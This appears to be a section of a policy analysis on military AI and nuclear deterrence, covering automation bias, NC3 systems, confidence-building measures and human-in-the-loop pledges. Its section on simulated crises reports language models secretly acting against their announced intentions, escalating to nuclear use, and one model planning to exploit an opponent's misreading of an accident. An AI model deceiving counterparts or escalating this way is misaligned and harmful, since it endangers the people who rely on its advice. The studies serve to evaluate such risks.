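Threats of retaliation may also be more useful here than in cyber conflict generally. Lonergan notes that the great powers have struggled to deter hostile cyber activity as a whole but have had more success deterring specific attacks in specific contexts. A threat to retaliate for attacks on nuclear command would be specific in this way, though the victim would still have to work out who the intruder was and what they intended.

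### Errors and false beliefs

War could also begin over false information. The workshops had already discussed unreliable and polluted data, and Davis was also concerned about how separate AI systems would interact. Allied armed forces will operate many systems from different contractors, each designed for its own purpose, and these will encounter foreign systems that the allies haven't tested. The results could be hard to predict or explain, and might include strikes on the wrong targets.

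Horowitz and colleagues use the idea of "tight coupling" to explain why such errors could spread. In a tightly coupled system, one action leads directly to another, with little time or opportunity for a person to intervene. Automation tends to tighten these links. For example, if one side's drone mistakes an exercise for an attack and the other side's defences respond automatically, two machines could exchange fire before any officer understood the mistake.

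Keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee safety. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operators of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. They had the final say over firing, but they trusted incorrect signals from their radar. Army investigators found this kind of trust throughout the Patriot units of the time. In 1983, by contrast, the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov doubted an early-warning system that reported five American missiles with the "highest" confidence. He put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and reported a malfunction. He was right, but a safety procedure that depends on one officer's gut feeling is not very reliable.

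Horowitz expects the danger to change as a technology matures. People tend to trust a new technology more than it deserves, so automation bias is most likely early on. After some accidents, they may trust it too little, and an officer might then ignore software that correctly identifies a false alarm. Trust should eventually match performance. This seems plausible for systems that people use every day, but operators of nuclear warning systems have few chances to learn how far to trust them because real attacks are so rare.

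Faked media could mislead leaders directly, or anger the public until leaders feel they have to act. Gasser and colleagues singled out India and Pakistan as nuclear-armed neighbours exposed to this kind of manipulation. One weakness in the argument is that leaders can also check a video against secret intelligence and through official channels. Fakes would be most dangerous if those checks also failed, or if a leader already expected an attack.

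### How AI could strengthen deterrence

AI could make false alarms less likely by processing signals from early-warning radar better. *Out of the Loop Again* presents both sides of this question. Optimists point out that AI can process huge amounts of data quickly. Pessimists reply that automated systems have failed before, and that there is very little real data on nuclear war with which to train them. Developers would have to rely heavily on simulated attacks, and a real one might look different.

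Deterrence is more likely to fail when governments misjudge each other, so reliable information about an opponent's intentions should help. But information about where the opponent keeps its retaliatory forces weakens deterrence, and governments can't easily acquire one kind without the other because many of the same satellites and programs provide both.

Davis emphasized regional deterrence. Russia and China have built missile systems to keep US forces out of nearby land and sea areas, which may make American allies doubt that the United States could defend them. AI could help US forces find the missile batteries and coordinate attacks on them. If that convinced Moscow and Beijing that an attack on an ally would fail, they would be less likely to start a war that could become nuclear. Developing the technology with allies could also strengthen the alliances. Davis expected wide deployment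 of AI-supported intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance to affect regional stability within five to ten years, but warned that nobody yet had an overall design for connecting the separate systems.

However, software that can find a mobile conventional missile could probably help find a mobile nuclear one. Davis also recognised that if regional deterrence failed, Russia or China might use nuclear weapons to avoid a humiliating defeat. The same American advantage could therefore make a war less likely to start but more likely to escalate.

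Uncrewed nuclear forces present a similar trade-off. A submarine or bomber without a crew could stay out much longer, which might give a country with few weapons a more secure second strike, but nobody would be on board to notice if something went wrong. Russia has described a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon, although its status is disputed.

Davis also argued that AI competition could be stabilising if it preserved a balance of power, since rivals would eventually develop their own versions of each system. This is the weakest of the stabilising arguments, because copying an opponent's offensive technology doesn't make either side's forces more likely to survive. Two countries that can each destroy the other's nuclear forces are evenly matched, but each has a strong reason to strike first.

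### "Forever altering" and a steady calculus

The title *AI and the Military: Forever Altering Strategic Stability* is hard to reconcile with the conclusions of the people closest to the project. Davis wrote in the March 2019 text that the fundamental calculus of deterrence "remains sturdy", and in the October article that it "remains steady". Gasser and colleagues reported that none of the near-term applications discussed in September would fundamentally change the logic of deterrence.

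Part of the conflict disappears if we separate how governments weigh an attack from the estimates they use. In the worked example, both governments weigh an attack against retaliation in the same way before and after AI arrives, but the expected retaliation falls from 9.5 weapons to about two. That drop could be enough to make the defender put its missiles on a hair trigger. AI could therefore make the world much less stable without changing how deterrence works.

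The word "Forever" in the title is harder to defend. Davis expected any advantage to be temporary, because opponents would develop countermeasures and acquire the same technology. Lonergan argues against such sweeping claims and sees a great deal of hype about AI's power to transform deterrence. Because there are many kinds of military AI and of deterrence, Lonergan argues, the effect will depend on the application, the countries involved and how the technology develops. The 2019 report's argument fits this view better than its title does. Military AI includes both programs that hunt for submarines, which weaken strategic stability, and programs that filter false alarms out of radar data, which strengthen it.

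## What was advised, and what simulations and government practice show

The Institute for Security and Technology's account of *AI and the Military* includes no recommendations. Most of the project's advice on deterrence comes from the September 2018 workshop and from Davis, and it is general. More specific proposals came later, some from the Institute.

### Advice from the workshop and from Davis

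Several of the September experts wanted more experimentation and development before anyone built AI into lethal weapons or the systems that help commanders decide when to use them. Gasser and colleagues also reported the warning against taking people out of the loop for the sake of speed. Participants agreed that these issues were "ripe for discussion" at future strategic stability talks between the United States, Russia and China.

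Participants had less faith in treaties. AI might help inspectors verify other arms control agreements, but participants doubted that traditional arms control could limit AI itself, because most of it has both civilian and military uses. Software is also harder to inspect than missile silos, which an inspector can count. The same program for recognising vehicles in satellite images could find lorries for a shipping company or missile launchers for an air force, and its owner can change it as soon as the inspector leaves.

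Gasser and colleagues thought hotlines between leaders might not adapt easily either, though they didn't explain why. Speed is probably part of the reason. A hotline helps when leaders have time to call and can explain what their own forces are doing, and AI could leave them less time and make their forces' actions harder to explain.

Davis (2019) wanted military AI to be part of a wider deterrence strategy. This makes sense, because officials who judge each system separately could miss its side effects on an opponent's nuclear forces. But officials can't tell from this advice which systems to give up.

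All of this advice lacks detail. Gasser and colleagues did not say how reliable a weapon should be, or name any concession that Washington might offer Moscow or Beijing. The last panel was supposed to discuss American priorities for using AI to enhance deterrence, but most of the report's account of it concerns risks.

The call for more experimentation is also hard to follow, because testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. They could run that many trials of software that orders spare parts, but nearly all the trials of software that detects nuclear attacks would have to be simulations. The participants themselves thought it was too early for definitive judgements about AI's long-term effects.

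### Where AI could fit into nuclear command

Technology for Global Security soon took up the narrower question of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, Reiner and Wehsener (2019) responded to Lowther and McGiffin's proposal for an automated strategic response system. They argued that the United States already had older kinds of AI in its NC3 and would certainly add more, so the useful questions were where to put it, how much to use and at what risk.

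Their main contribution was a rough count of the American NC3 systems that might use deep learning. They found public information on 99 systems and, after interviewing specialists in AI and NC3, judged about 39 percent to be plausible candidates. Most of their examples were in communications, such as signal processing and submarine radio rooms, which are far removed from the decision to launch. None of the designers they had spoken to had mentioned plans to use deep learning in these systems.

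Reiner and Wehsener also suggested that 93 or more systems could eventually use it. They took 39 percent of 240, the highest estimate they found for the total number of systems. The lowest estimate, 107, would give about 42. Both figures assume that the secret systems resemble those with public information, which outsiders can't check. The count also leaves out most space systems, which they considered prime candidates.

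"AI and the Military: Forever Altering Strategic Stability" describes benefits that include better detection of false alarms and of unusual network activity. Its most interesting concern is about errors that build up when many systems pass information to one another. It also raises the question of how deep learning would affect "dual phenomenology", which means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and ground radars.

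Suppose two kinds of sensor each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both will raise false alarms on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But if a tenth of the false alarms come from a shared flaw, perhaps because developers trained both on the same simulated attacks, this will happen about once in 27 years. These invented numbers show why two AI systems that agree may provide much less reassurance than two sensors that work in different ways.

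Reiner and Wehsener recommended rigorous testing and much closer cooperation between the government and technology experts, especially those in Silicon Valley. Their own organisation worked to bring such people together, so it isn't surprising that they saw a need for this. They did not say how much risk would be acceptable or which of the candidate systems should not use deep learning.

The organisation returned to the subject in its 2023 study, and its CATALINK project took up crisis communications despite the workshop's doubts about hotlines.

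### Confidence-building measures

Governments can also try to reduce the risks without a formal treaty, through confidence-building measures such as sharing information, announcing exercises in advance or agreeing on rules for forces that operate near each other. CNAS (2021) thought that discussing such measures early could make governments more likely to adopt them. It also judged that the military pursuit of AI looked more like the routine adoption of computers than a fervent arms race, which is a more hopeful view than the one Gasser and colleagues reached.

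In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposes several measures:

- Nuclear powers could promise to keep a human in the loop for launch decisions, even if they use AI for early warning.
- They could negotiate an "autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the American-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which they would share information about autonomous systems in the field and tell each other about accidents.
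- They could share technology or practices that make weapons safer without making them more capable. The model here is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Horowitz admits that it is unclear what the equivalent for AI would be.

Sixty countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States issued in 2023. In 2025, an international commission on military AI went further, proposing legally binding limits on AI in nuclear command and control.

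The governments most tempted by automation may be the least willing to sign the promise on launch decisions. Under the incidents agreement, if one side said its drone had attacked by mistake, the other would have to decide whether to believe it, because outsiders can't see how autonomous a drone is. Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime, and credits the original naval agreement with only a mild reduction in the risk of accidental conflict. That still seems worth having, since the agreement would require little of either side and even rivals want to avoid a war that neither intended.

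### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can't run experiments on real nuclear crises, so some simulate them with language models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. Newer versions have since replaced all three models.

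On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that pushed the action one to three steps higher. The opponent saw the resulting action but was not told it was an accident.

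At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The rates for individual models were lower, because sometimes only one of the two players did so:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

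Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and strikes were poor deterrents, since opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of them.

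Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo, the norm against any use of nuclear weapons, did little to restrain the models, and suggests that they may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. The game's rules offer a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. The player who chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model trying to win had a good reason to escalate. But the rules did not make escalation inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played itself in one scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

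The most useful result for the theory of crisis stability is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This fits Davis's fear that faster crises leave less room for restraint. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference.

The accidents are relevant to Horowitz's incidents agreement. After one accidental escalation, a model reasoned that its opponent would now overestimate its recklessness, and that it could exploit this mistake. A government could make the same calculation and stay silent about a real accident, or it could falsely call a deliberate attack an accident.

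*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test with a simpler format. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The researchers varied the country and the wording to turn the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight models, which produced 380,560 responses.

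In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of responses, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its responses. Averaged across the models, the combined share was 31 percent when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Real nuclear doctrines also differ, so this gap isn't necessarily bias. In a smaller follow-up check, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

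The answers also varied between runs. All five runs of an escalation prompt gave the same answer only 43 percent of the time, and in 24 percent of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation was expected, because Jensen and colleagues used a setting that allows some randomness. But a staff officer who asked only once would see a confident recommendation, with no sign that the next run might contradict it.

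Nuclear use is rare in one study and almost universal in the other, and repetition may explain much of the gap. Games in Payne's study averaged about 31 separate decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, almost half of the games would include it. The scoring rules, the different models and the way each side responded to the other could account for the rest. A model that looks safe when it answers one question could therefore still be dangerous in a long crisis.

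We can't infer from either study how likely real leaders are to use nuclear weapons. The models had nothing at stake, and real leaders have got through every nuclear crisis since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' choices, but they cite an earlier US-China war game, without nuclear options, in which Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. The experiments are much better evidence about AI advisers, and they give good reason not to rely on a language model's advice in a crisis without first testing that model repeatedly, under time pressure and over many turns.

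### Whether leaders have kept launch authority

The public record supports the September forecast that leaders, democratic or autocratic, would not knowingly hand launch authority to a machine. The US Defense Department promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. France, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement on human control the same year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. Their agreement was a small step towards the talks the workshop had recommended, but it did not include Russia.

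According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have now made some commitment of this kind. North Korea's absence is more worrying because Horowitz expects it to be among the states most tempted by automation.

These commitments are reassuring but limited, because they are easy to make and difficult for other countries to verify. There may also be a strategic reason to break them. Payne cites the survey experiments in *Out of the Loop Again*, which suggest that automating a nuclear threat may make it more credible because people have less control over it. A government might therefore automate its response, or pretend to have done so, to frighten an opponent. But surveys measure what people think of such threats, which is weak evidence about what a leader would do.

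A more likely problem is that leaders will still formally make the decision but depend on software for almost everything they know at the time. A president could personally order a launch because an AI system had reported an attack, ranked the possible responses and estimated that only six minutes remained. That would satisfy a narrow promise of human control. The American commitment is better because it also covers the actions that inform the decision, but it does not specify which of those actions count as critical.

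Experiments on automation bias show why having a person check the machine may not be enough. Horowitz describes how Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people doing a monitoring task with and without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse, missing events it failed to flag and following its bad recommendations even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. The task was not nuclear warning, and trained officers might do better. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn have also found that people who know little about AI are especially likely to trust it too much, so training is one of the more practical ways to reduce the risk.

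Armed forces have adopted language models quickly. Jensen and colleagues cite the Pentagon's launch of its GenAI.mil platform in December 2025 and a Washington Post report from March 2026 that Anthropic's Claude was central to the American campaign in Iran. These are not nuclear systems, but the same commanders and intelligence agencies would be involved in a crisis that turned nuclear. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, describes militaries as rapidly integrating AI into all their operations, "including potentially" nuclear command. The word "potentially" is appropriate because governments keep most details of these systems secret.

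In *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), the association also calls the human-in-the-loop principle, a promise about the final decision, necessary but "woefully insufficient". The experiments on automation bias support that judgement. A stronger commitment would also cover early warning and the advice that reaches leaders, for example by requiring at least one source of warning that doesn't depend on AI. It would be just as hard to verify, but a government would have good reason to adopt it even if its rivals did not, because its own false alarms endanger it too.

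Wider nuclear competition could make such restraint harder. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia all want to upgrade their arsenals, partly by deploying more strategic weapons, to close what they see as gaps in their deterrents. By Horowitz's reasoning, any of them that loses confidence in its deterrent will be more tempted by automation.
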